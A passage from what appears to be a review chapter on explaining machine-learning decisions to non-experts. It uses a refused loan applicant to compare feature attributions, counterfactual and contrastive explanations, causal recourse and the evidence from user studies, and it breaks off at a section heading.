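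In an earlier experiment, reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. They recruited 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They used only simple models, so that every explanation was faithful and any mistake had to come from how participants read it. For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer", one about something the explanation showed and one about something it did not show.

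| Explanation | What it showed | Correct about what it showed | What people wrongly read into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | How much the model relies on each input overall | 68% | Whether an input raises or lowers the risk |
| Map of two inputs | How the prediction changes as those two vary | 85% | That these two inputs are the most important |
| Counterfactual explanation | Changed values that would give a low-risk prediction | 53% | That the inputs it changes are the most important |
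| The model itself | The equation, or the whole decision tree | 50% | That the first input tested in the tree is the most important |

Participants did much worse on questions about what the explanations left out. They did best with the counterfactual explanation, but even then 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". People over-interpreted most the explanations they understood best and rated easiest. Those who read too much into the importance chart were more confident than those who saw its limits.

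The importance chart described the whole model, so it differs from an attribution for one person. It had no plus or minus signs, and participants supplied the direction themselves, which is a reason to show signed contributions. *CoAX* (2026), a small study of 20 undergraduates, also supports this. Participants shown importance without direction reasoned about it in three different ways, while signed attributions led to one common strategy.

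The low scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average, and people taking a quiz may be reluctant to say that a question has no answer. The counterfactual's small advantage may also partly reflect confusion, since barely half of them understood what it did show.

### Adding context

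If people fill gaps in an explanation with guesses, the interface could supply the missing information. Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, tested this with 80 people who knew little about machine learning or insurance. They advised an invented customer, a 43-year-old woman who wanted to insure a car she shared with her 21-year-old daughter. A model set the price, and the interface showed each input on a card with its SHAP contribution in euros.

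One group of participants saw only these cards. A second group also got three kinds of context: an introduction to how the system worked and how to read the cards, a sentence from an insurance specialist on why each input matters to the price, and a card stating that the model did not use the customer's gender. A third group could sort the cards and see what the price would have been with other values. The last group had both the context and these controls.

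Participants then judged 22 statements about which inputs the model used, whether each raised or lowered the price, and whether the effects would be the same for someone else. Those with context got 15.49 right on average, compared with 14.34 for those without it. This difference is small and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The controls did not improve understanding, as people who had them averaged 14.68 and people without them averaged 15.13.

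However, context raised satisfaction from 3.96 to 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the controls raised it from 4.11 to 4.53. Both increases were statistically significant. A team that measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the controls worked. Bove suggests that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation may please them, and the same could be true of banks.

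The context is still worth including. It takes a few sentences, and the card about gender provides information that contributions can't, because an input the model doesn't use would normally not appear on the screen. But a score of 15.49 out of 22 still means many mistakes, so the added text did not make attributions easy to understand.

### Whether non-experts should see attributions at all

Some researchers conclude that attributions are the wrong thing to show non-experts. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites studies in which non-experts often could not understand a model from importance scores alone. In *XALIGN* (2026), even expert users of a visual analysis tool, who found the attributions fairly easy to read, all said it was harder to tell why the model had made a particular prediction. They could see which inputs mattered but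 not how the inputs worked together.

Another objection, a technical one, is that the numbers may be too unreliable to show anyone. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). An applicant who gets one of these lists can't tell that another method would have ranked her inputs differently.

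Correlated inputs cause some of this disagreement. Suppose the bank also records monthly salary, which the formula ignores but which always moves in step with annual income. If the program swaps in baseline values one input at a time, salary contributes 0 and income −0.5. Another version of the Shapley value estimates what the missing inputs probably are from the known ones. Since either figure can be worked out from the other, this version splits the credit and gives each −0.25. For a linear model, weight times difference always holds when the program swaps in baseline values, but it holds with this other version only if the inputs are independent.

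For someone asking which of her details the model used, −0.25 for salary is plainly wrong, so an interface for non-experts should use the version that swaps values. However, that version can run the model on impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The training data included no one like that, so the model's output may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey describe how a developer could exploit this by training a model to discriminate against real applicants but give fair outputs on the unrealistic cases that LIME and some versions of SHAP use. The explanations would then hide the discrimination, which is a particular risk here because the company that builds the model usually also supplies the explanation.

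Defenders of attribution reasonably reply that many of the methods that disagree measure different things, because they use different baselines or different definitions of leaving an input out. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn something about the methods from a disagreement only when those choices match. How unstable the numbers are also depends on the model. The contributions for the loan formula are exact and anyone can check them with a calculator, but those for a large model explained by random sampling are estimates, so the bank should repeat the calculation before relying on their order.

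The objection that people misread attributions is harder to answer because it applies even to the loan formula, where nothing is uncertain. Still, about two-thirds of the answers about what an attribution showed were correct, and withholding the attribution could hide a wrong entry. If a rule leaves out the missed payment, neither the loan officer nor the applicant has a reason to check it.

The evidence therefore supports showing attributions to non-experts as an answer to "why", provided that the interface names the baseline, shows the direction of each contribution and states what the numbers cannot answer. For the refused applicant, that could read:

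"Your score was 3.3 points lower than the average approved applicant's. Your debt accounts for 1.0 points of the difference, your income for 0.9, your missed payment for 0.8 and your time in your job for 0.6. These figures explain this decision only. They do not show what you would need to change to get the loan."

If repeated calculations put the inputs in different orders, the bank should not rank them. It can list the inputs that lowered the score every time and leave out the decimals, which would suggest more precision than the method has.

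## Answering why not: what would have changed the output

A feature attribution compares the applicant with a baseline that the bank picked. But when she asks why the bank refused her, she is usually comparing the refusal with the approval she expected. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from fields such as philosophy and psychology and concluded that people who ask for explanations generally want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they mention only the first.

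### Working out what the person expected

Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". His example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

Knowing the foil also makes the answer shorter. If a program labels a picture as a beetle and someone asks why it didn't choose "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. An explanation without a foil would have to cover everything else that makes something a beetle.

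Some philosophers think a "why" question can have no foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people asking out of curiosity may want the full chain of causes. They also point out that people compare different kinds of things. Our applicant could mean "Why not an approval?", "Why did you approve my colleague?" or "Why did you approve me two years ago?" Answering the second question requires the colleague's data, which the bank can't show her, and answering the third requires her old application and perhaps an old formula.

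The simplest way to learn the foil is to ask, for example with a button for each of the other outputs. If asking is impractical, Miller suggests inferring the foil from what is unusual about the case, or even from the person's gestures and eye movements. Some algorithms use the output the model came closest to giving, which may not be the one the person had in mind.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recommended exercises. A second model predicted the foil, which was what an average person would have recommended, and the system explained only the points on which the two recommendations differed. In an experiment with 628 people, some participants got predicted foils, some got random ones, and some supplied their own by making a decision first.

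Accuracy and learning did not differ significantly between guessed foils and participants' own, but participants felt more competent and autonomous with the guessed ones. They also learned more from guessed foils than from random ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. Guessing therefore seems a reasonable way to spare people using a model's advice from having to supply their own foil. It matters less for refused applicants, whose foil is nearly always an approval.

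Buçinca and colleagues also distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations, which people often confuse. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, a contrastive one shows what favours one output over another without changing any inputs. The distinction blurs when there are only two outputs. If the bank also offered a smaller loan to applicants scoring at least −1.0, this applicant would have missed it by 0.4 points, and a debt of €16,000 would have been low enough to qualify.

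### The closest case with the other output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by finding the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the other output. Their method looks for the changed data x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed data, and y′ is the score she needs, 0. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and d measures how far the changed data is from her own. The program repeats the search, raising λ each time to increase the penalty, until the score is close enough to 0.

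The loan formula is simple enough to solve by hand. The applicant is 1.4 points short, so an income of €68,000, a debt of €6,000 or nine years in the job would each bring approval if nothing else changed. Removing the missed payment alone leaves her score at −0.6. Removing it and cutting her debt to €14,000 brings her score to exactly 0, which is useful to know if the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. If she did miss the payment, she can't undo it, so the search should exclude that change.

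Which of the three single changes she sees depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, the bank takes the median income of its past applicants, works out how far each applicant's income is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. Suppose the result is €15,000 for income, €5,000 for debt and three years for time in the job. The table compares this measure with two cruder ones that simply add up the changes.

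| How the bank measures distance | Income of €68,000 | Debt of €6,000 | Nine years in the job | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of euros and years | 28 | 14 | 7 | Nine years in the job |
| Thousands of euros and months | 28 | 14 | 84 | A debt of €6,000 |
| Each change divided by its MAD | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | An income of €68,000 |

Counting time in months instead of years is enough to change the explanation, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Dividing by the spread removes this dependence on units, but the explanation then depends on who applied to the bank before her. The division also fails if more than half of past applicants never missed a payment, because the median absolute deviation (MAD) for missed payments is then zero and the developer has to choose another scale.

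Adding up plain differences tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, while squaring the differences first spreads the change across more of them. With squared differences on the same scale, the applicant would see an income of about €53,400, a debt of about €17,000 and just over four years in the job.

Wachter and colleagues found similar effects in a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, using unscaled squared differences produced a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. Using the MAD measure left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

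### Limits on the search

The closest case with a different output can be useless even when distance is measured sensibly. In image recognition, a change too small for a person to notice can give a picture a different label, often because the altered picture is no longer quite like any real one. Developers therefore limit the search. They favour changes to few inputs, keep values within a plausible range, and hold fixed whatever the person can't change. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) did this for a model of house prices by fixing the postcode, requiring at least one bathroom and allowing no construction year after 2024.

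Developers can also produce several alternatives. Wachter and colleagues start the search from different random points, which can lead to different solutions, and later methods favor alternatives that differ from one another. Röber and colleagues warn that some of these methods don't guarantee that the output changes, so the bank should run the model on every alternative before showing it.

Holding an input fixed can hide that it affected the output. In the law school example, the search changed Black students' race to white, which revealed that the model's predictions depended on race. If the researchers had held race fixed, the search would not have produced this evidence. An interface whose counterfactuals vary only changeable inputs should therefore also show an attribution that includes the others.

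The closest case is also right at the edge of approval, so if the applicant reapplies with a debt of €6,100 instead of €6,000, the model refuses her again. An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper bound for each input instead of a single value. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds a region of counterfactuals from which the person can choose.

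For the applicant, one such region is an income of €44,000 to €50,000 with a debt of €4,000 to €8,000, if her other figures stay the same. Even the worst combination, €44,000 and €8,000, scores exactly 0. The two ranges apply only together, since a debt of €8,000 with her present income would still mean a refusal. The upper limit on income could mislead her into thinking that earning €55,000 would hurt her chances. With this formula, "at least €44,000" and "at most €8,000" would be clearer.

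### What people would rather change

A small distance is supposed to mean an easy change. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether people agree. In a pilot study, 20 people read 20 invented loan refusals and chose between two sets of changes for each. One set was closer by a standard measure, and the other by a measure the researchers had weighted to reflect how hard each change would be.

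Participants preferred the set of changes that the standard measure rated closest in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers' own assumptions about which changes were hard matched participants' preferences even less often, because participants disagreed about this among themselves. One, for example, would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrow less.

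In the follow-up, 41 people each took part in two interviews. The researchers used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found each kind of change. In the second, participants chose between two sets of changes, and 80.2% of the time they preferred the set that the estimates rated as easier for them. The interviewer also made some changes gradually larger until the participant switched to the other set or rejected both. Most participants had clear limits, and one ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the figures did not change their choices.

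From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built a two-stage model in which a person first rejects any set that exceeds one of their limits, then picks the closest remaining set by their own weights. The model correctly predicted the choice in 27 of 32 scenarios (84.37%), but that is a small sample, and the researchers tested the model on the same data they had used to build it. The 80.2% figure is better evidence because the weights came from an earlier interview. Even so, participants only imagined being refused, and the researchers recruited many of them through student mailing lists and personal contacts.

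A bank can hardly ask every refused applicant to make 25 comparisons, but it can ask an applicant for her limits, as Choudhury and colleagues suggest. Suppose she could earn at most €8,000 more, pay off at most €6,000 and wait at most two years. She could then make none of the three single changes. But an income of €48,000, a debt of €14,000 and four years in the job would together bring her score to exactly 0. A program that favours changing as few inputs as possible could easily miss this option.

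### One alternative or several

Bove tested whether non-experts benefit from seeing several counterfactuals. She analysed answers from 109 people who knew little about machine learning or finance. They had all read about a 26-year-old designer whose loan application had failed. One group saw a single counterfactual. A second saw 23 on separate cards, each changing one or two inputs. A third saw the same 23 cards with labels showing how feasible each change was and tools to sort and filter the cards.

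People who saw one counterfactual answered 4.16 of seven questions correctly on average, compared with 5.14 for those with 23 cards and 5.0 for those who also had the labels and tools. Both improvements were statistically significant. Satisfaction was low in all three groups, and only the group with the tools was significantly more satisfied than the group with one counterfactual.

Written answers showed why a single example can fail. Of the 35 people who commented on it, 21 added reasons of their own, such as the lack of a savings account. Fewer people did this when they saw several examples, but 15 mistakenly thought that changes from separate cards belonged together. One wanted the designer to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, which were changes from three different cards.

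If our applicant made this mistake, she would raise her income, pay off debt and stay in her job for seven more years when any one of these would be enough. With a more complicated model, the combination might not even lead to approval. The interface should therefore put "Any one of these would have been enough" above the list. The study compared one example with 23, so it doesn't show how many examples are best.

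### An answer without changed inputs

For some questions, changed inputs make little sense. A patient who asks why a model predicted flu and not a cold probably doesn't want to know which symptoms would have led to a cold diagnosis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, answer such questions with the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact favours one output over another:

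weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

Here e is the evidence, h is the predicted output and h′ is the foil. If fever is twice as likely with flu as with a cold, its weight is log 2, or about 0.7, in favour of flu. A negative weight would favour a cold. The weights of several facts add up. When there are many possible outputs, the method rules them out in stages, for example bacterial diseases first and then the other viral ones.

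The method also separates the evidence for an output from how common that output is overall. Suppose the bank's model refuses one applicant for every four it approves, and a missed payment is three times as common among the refused. A missed payment then raises the odds of refusal from 1:4 to 3:4, so on this evidence alone approval is still more likely. The interface could show the applicant this evidence as "A missed payment is three times as common among applicants we refuse as among those we approve."

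This explains what counted against her without suggesting that she change anything, but it doesn't tell her what would have changed the output. It also requires good estimates of how often facts occur with each output. When inputs are related, the weight of each one depends on which others the program has already counted. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried their tool on ten machine learning practitioners, most of whom used it successfully, though some struggled with the starting probabilities. Non-experts would probably struggle with these more.

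### What the method assumes about people's lives

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) objects that counterfactual explanations treat changes to inputs as if they were actions. The applicant can't simply set her income to €68,000. She could ask for a raise, work more hours or change employer, but changing employer would reset her years in the job. If the explanation mentions only income, she may not know that those years also count.

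The spread of the training data also doesn't show how hard a change is. By that measure, a year in the job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, but neither figure reflects the applicant's circumstances. For example, someone who needs a new job's health insurance won't stay in the old job to get a loan.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that the model itself can make the advice go wrong. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would lose her advantage. The bank might retrain the model before she reapplies. If the bank offers loans at several interest rates, it must choose which rate the counterfactual leads to, and could choose the most profitable.

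Several of the techniques above partly answer these objections. Showing alternatives lets the applicant choose, and asking about her limits takes into account how hard each change would be for her. Barocas and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people may not be able to state every constraint, and a lender trying to discover the rest would have to pry into their health and family lives. Showing more alternatives also reveals more of the model. Anyone who could try different inputs and see the exact score could work out our bank's formula from five well-chosen runs, although a large model would take far more.

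Wachter and colleagues defend ignoring how inputs affect one another because one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find mistakes in their data, and a single entry can be wrong on its own. They add that an accurate model of how the inputs depend on one another would be extremely hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues also propose that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the changes gets the loan even if the model has been retrained.

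The objection is much stronger against counterfactuals used as advice than against those used to answer "why not". "With a debt of €6,000 and everything else the same, the model would have approved you" is true whether or not the applicant can afford to repay €14,000. "Pay off €14,000 and you will get the loan" also depends on her other circumstances and the bank's future decisions. Unless the bank will honour the figure until a stated date, the interface should use the first wording and add that the model may change before she reapplies.

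## Saying what caused what

A counterfactual explanation describes the bank's formula, but an applicant can easily mistake it for advice about her life. She can easily misread the word "because" in the same way.

### Two meanings of "because"

Suppose the bank writes, "We refused the loan because you have €20,000 of debt." This can mean that the debt figure changed the model's output, which the bank can check by entering a lower figure and running the model again. It can also mean that if the applicant actually paid off her debt, she would get the loan or be more likely to repay it, but the bank can't confirm that by rerunning the model.

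A model learns which inputs went along with repayment in past cases, whatever the reason. People with many years in one job may repay more often because their income is secure, or because the habits that keep them in a job also make them careful with money. If only the habits matter, staying longer in her job would raise the applicant's score without making her more likely to repay. A counterfactual explanation doesn't require knowing these causes because, as *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* says, the explanation need not reflect reality beyond the model.

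Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish what predicts an outcome from what causes it. They asked 93 people to advise Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An invented AI predicted that he earned less than £30,000, using nine facts that included his education, whether he owned an office plant and whether he rented a penthouse. Renting a penthouse may be a good sign of a high salary but doesn't cause one.

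One group heard nothing about the AI, a second saw its prediction, and a third also saw a counterfactual for each fact, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The third group recommended the changes more strongly than either of the others, but did not rate the facts as significantly better predictors of salary than the second group did. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise a salary. The effect was fairly small, and the groups did not differ significantly on education and job sector, which people already saw as causes.

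In a second experiment with 271 people, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, that a correlated factor doesn't necessarily cause a higher salary, and that the explanations describe only these correlations. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note lowered recommendations to about the same level as among those who saw only the prediction. Participants read the note on a separate page and got a reminder before the questions, so a line at the bottom of a refusal letter may well have less effect.

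### From the nearest counterfactual to the cheapest action

To say what an action would achieve, the bank needs a model of the applicant's circumstances as well as the model that scores her. A structural causal model is a set of equations describing which quantities change which others, and by how much. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) defines it by four parts: the observed quantities, the background quantities that the model leaves unexplained, an equation for each observed quantity, and the probabilities of the background quantities. A causal graph is a drawing of the same model, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

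An intervention sets one quantity to a chosen value and drops the equation that normally determines it. The other equations stay in force, so the change passes on to whatever the quantity affects. Suppose that each extra €1,000 of income lets the applicant reduce her debt by €500. In thousands of euros,

debt = b − 0.5 × income

where b stands for everything else that affects her debt. The calculation has three steps:

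1. Work out b from her present figures. With a debt of 20 and an income of 40, b is 40.
2. Set her income to the new value, say 54.
3. Calculate what follows. Her debt falls to 40 − 27 = 13, and her score is 2.7 − 1.3 + 0.4 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 0, an approval.

A rise of €14,000 in her income is therefore enough. The figure in the counterfactual explanation was €28,000 because it kept her debt at €20,000. The equation works in only one direction, so if a relative paid off her debt, her income would still be €40,000.

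Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose that systems giving advice should search for the cheapest intervention instead of the nearest counterfactual. For a person with data x, the program looks for the action A that solves

minimise cost(A) such that the model approves x after A and its consequences

In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. A person with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 could qualify with another $5,000 in savings. If people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would also be enough, because it would add $3,000 to the person's savings. The researchers measure effort by dividing each change by the range of that input, and by this measure adding $5,000 to savings takes about twice as much effort as getting the raise.

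They also tried the method on German credit data, for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. Following advice from counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention for a logistic regression model, and 65% more for a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual meant waiting six years, while the intervention meant waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. But these differences depend on a causal graph that the researchers assumed and on a formula for effort, and nobody asked the applicants which they would prefer.

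Consequences can also work against the person. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender requires income to exceed spending by a fixed amount. Someone who spends half of any extra income needs a raise twice as large as the shortfall, and no raise is enough for someone who spends all of it. If our applicant borrowed another €500 for each extra €1,000 she earned, the 0.05 points gained from income would cancel the 0.05 lost to debt, and no raise would get her approved. The scoring formula is the same in every case, so the bank can't use it to determine which one applies to her.

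### One action can change several inputs

As Barocas and colleagues pointed out, changing employers would reset the applicant's years in the job. If a new job raises her income to €68,000 and her debt is unchanged, her score is 3.4 − 2.0 + 0 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.4, and the bank refuses her again. She would need a starting salary of €76,000. If the higher salary let her pay off €500 of debt for each extra €1,000 she earned, a job at €58,000 would be enough, but only after she had paid off €9,000.

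Karimi and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it to later work. A bank using their method would therefore have to describe "change employer" as a separate action and list every input it affects. It would also have to decide whether an action replaces an existing relationship or adds to it. Someone who borrows from family to increase their savings will presumably keep saving part of their salary, so the loan adds to what they would have saved.

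*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) combines causal recourse with each person's own limits on what they can change. Our applicant would just reach 0 by earning €8,000 more, paying off €6,000 and waiting two years. If the raise lets her pay off €4,000, she has to find only the other €2,000 elsewhere, which makes the same target easier to reach.

### A causal graph that people can change

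Hoque and Mueller (2021) built *Outcome-Explorer*, an interface that shows the causal graph to non-experts. They first interviewed ten people who had used online services such as credit card applications. Eight described repeatedly changing their entries to get a better decision and work out the rules, and eight had compared their result with a friend's. Six said they eventually had to contact a human because the automated service didn't explain particular rules.

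In the interface, an expert first builds the graph by reviewing arrows that a program proposes from the data and correcting any that make no sense. Non-experts then see each input as a circle with a dial, joined by arrows whose thickness shows the strength of the effect. Turning one dial changes the result and the inputs further along the arrows. If a person sets one of those inputs by hand, the arrows leading into it fade because its causes no longer determine it. A second set of dials lets people compare two cases, and a meter shows how common a combination of values is.

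For the loan, turning up the income would turn down the debt, until the applicant entered a debt figure herself.

Eighteen people without training in machine learning used both a version with only the graph and SHAP charts with boxes for changing the inputs. Both versions ran the same model. One task was to lower the predicted price of a house from $35,000 to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible. With the graph, participants made 3.00 changes on average to inputs that could not affect the result at that point, compared with 5.68 with SHAP. They rated their understanding at 6.11 out of 7 with the graph and 4.34 with SHAP.

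However, the graph did not make people measurably more efficient at reaching the result they wanted. The total number of changes (10.21 and 12.74), their total size and the time taken did not differ significantly, and neither did participants' trust. The SHAP charts also showed that the irrelevant inputs contributed nothing, but some participants suspected that these inputs might have an indirect effect or matter later, and the graph settled that question.

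This modestly supports showing a graph, but the result may not carry over to a bank. In Outcome-Explorer, the causal model also makes the prediction, so one graph explains both the causes and the prediction. A bank with an ordinary scoring model would need a second model for the applicant's circumstances, and the applicant would have to distinguish between the two. The participants were all between 19 and 35, and the designers limit the graph to about seven inputs.

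Three machine learning researchers who tried the tool asked for disclaimers, because an arrow may be right for one task but not in general. People would probably find a wrong arrow very convincing, given how participants in the salary experiments responded to a single sentence about an office plant.

### A better score or a better chance of repaying

Even a correct causal model of the inputs can produce bad advice. Suppose the applicant borrows €14,000 from her brother to pay off bank debt. If the bank doesn't record the family loan, her recorded debt falls to €6,000 and her score reaches 0, although she owes as much as before. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls an action gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome being predicted, which here is whether she repays. An action that makes the outcome itself better is an improvement.

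*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that admits visitors according to their predicted risk of having Covid. Cough drops can lower the predicted risk by hiding a symptom, while vaccination lowers the actual risk. The method of Karimi and colleagues may recommend the cough drops, because it models how inputs affect one another but leaves out the infection. ICR adds the predicted outcome, here infection, to the causal model and recommends only actions likely to improve it.

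The comparison used simulated data with a known causal model. Where gaming the model was easy, both counterfactuals and Karimi's method led to almost no improvement. In a simulated hiring case, these methods recommended that applicants add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort.

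An applicant might reasonably prefer the easier route. König and colleagues reply that if the lender guarantees the result, it must approve people who are no better able to repay, and if it doesn't, applicants may make the effort and still be rejected because the model has since changed. This is a good objection to Wachter and colleagues' proposal to treat every counterfactual as a promise. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified against a model used for a morally questionable purpose.

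The advice itself can change the model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, simulated what happens when many rejected applicants follow a recommendation and the model owner retrains the model on data that includes them. If they have all inflated their GitHub profiles, activity there no longer indicates skill, so the new model gives it less weight and rejects them again. In a test based on college admissions data, retraining reduced acceptance by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactuals or ordinary causal recourse, but did not reduce it for those who had followed improvement-focused advice.

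The researchers deliberately made gaming the easier option, so readers can infer little about a typical lender from the size of the fall. Still, they advise model owners to recommend only changes that can improve a person's qualifications.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem from the lender's side in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* by training the scoring model to account for people's likely responses. On partly simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, this led to smaller errors than ordinary training, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly. The responses were all simulated, and the method requires the causal graph in advance.

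For our bank, the question is which of the four inputs affect repayment. Debt probably does, since every instalment on an old loan leaves less money for a new one. Years in the job may only be a sign of something else that affects repayment.

### Whether every explanation must be causal

Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, review a longer dispute over whether all explanations are causal. On one side is the philosopher Wesley Salmon's account from 1984, in which explaining an event means fitting it into the causal structure that produced it. Yuan and his co-authors collect several arguments on the other side:

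- In many fields people know which facts go together but not what causes what, and a strict causal requirement would rule out explanation there altogether.
- Researchers disagree about what causation is and how deep an explanation must go. "The rock broke the window" satisfies some people, while others want the mechanics.
- Some good answers to "why" give a reason for believing something. If someone says it rained last night and you ask why they think so, "the grass is wet" is a good answer, although wet grass doesn't cause rain.

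Wet grass is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. Similarly, a missed payment can be good evidence that someone will not repay a loan, even if it doesn't cause them to default. So a bank can explain its prediction without knowing why people fail to repay.

But the explanation still makes a causal claim about the software, namely that the missed payment lowered the score. When experiments call a plain "because" sentence a "causal explanation", the term often means only this kind of claim. The bank can test the claim by running the model, and should not give the explanation if the claim fails.

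Advice, however, does require knowing what causes what in the world. König and colleagues write that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible", and the job example supports this. They also separate advice from explanations for people who want to contest a decision. If a model rates visitors from one country as a higher Covid risk because of an accidental pattern in the data, a visitor needs to know that her country counted, and telling her to get vaccinated would hide that. The two sides of the dispute are therefore largely answering different questions, and an interface needs causal knowledge of the world only for some of them.

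### When nobody knows the causal model

Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known. They argue that all advice relies on causal assumptions, even advice that never mentions causes, because reading a counterfactual as a plan assumes that changing one input leaves the others unchanged. They are right, but this justifies giving less advice rather than inventing a causal graph.

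A bank could try to learn the equations from its data. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) warns that this usually means assuming that no hidden factor affects several of the quantities, which can be unrealistic. An illness, for example, might reduce someone's income and increase their debt, and the bank would then overestimate how much a raise would reduce the debt. The survey also describes a method that gives a range for an action's effect instead of a single figure. If the bank knew only that the applicant would pay off between nothing and €500 for each extra €1,000 of income, it could say she needs a raise of between €14,000 and €28,000.

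Time adds more uncertainty. Plečko and colleagues compare a second application with retaking an exam. The student's ability may be the same, but sleep and stress will differ, so even a correct model of the first attempt doesn't determine the result of the second. The researchers show how to use records of the same people before and after they acted. A bank could collect such records from applicants who reapply, though those applicants may differ from the ones who give up.

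Until it has such evidence, the bank can sort its statements by what it would have to know to make them:

| Statement to the applicant | What the bank must know | Can it say this without a causal model? |
|---|---|---|
| "With a debt of €6,000 and everything else the same, the model would have approved you." | The formula | Yes |
| "If you change employer, your years in the job go back to 0." | How it defines the input | Yes |
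| "A raise of €14,000 would be enough." | How her debt would respond to the raise | No |
| "A new job at €68,000 would get you the loan." | What would happen to her other figures, and whether the formula will change | No |
| "Staying in your job makes you more likely to repay." | What causes people to repay | No |

The applicant often knows more about the consequences than the bank does. She knows whether a raise would go towards her debt, and whether it would require a new employer. The interface can therefore ask her to describe the whole situation she expects and then run the model on it. This gives her a reliable answer about the current formula without the bank having to guess how her life works:

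"With a debt of €6,000 and everything else the same, the model would have approved you. This describes how the model works, not what causes people to repay. If you are planning a change, you can enter all your figures as you expect them to be afterwards. For example, if you plan to change employer, you would enter 0 for years in your current job."

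## Which answer to show first: the experiments

The bank can truthfully tell the applicant which inputs lowered her score (a why answer) and which changes would have led to an approval (a why-not answer). Both fit on one screen, but one has to come first, and someone in a hurry may read only that one. Miller's survey suggests starting with the why-not answer, because people who ask for an explanation usually have another outcome in mind. An early pair of experiments favoured the why answer, and most later experiments have found small differences or none.

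### An early lead for why answers

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran two experiments, with 53 and 158 participants. They showed people examples of a system's behaviour, with one type of explanation or none, and then tested how well people understood the system. In the second experiment, people who got why answers did best, followed by those who got why-not answers. Both groups did better than people who got no explanation. Answers to "what if" and "how to get another output" helped little. The researchers advised designers to put why answers first.

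A modern counterfactual explanation is hard to place in these rankings because it answers both "why not", which did well, and "how to get another output", which did not. The experiments also predate LIME and SHAP by years, so they don't show how well people would understand a chart of attributions.

### The same reason with "because" and with "if"

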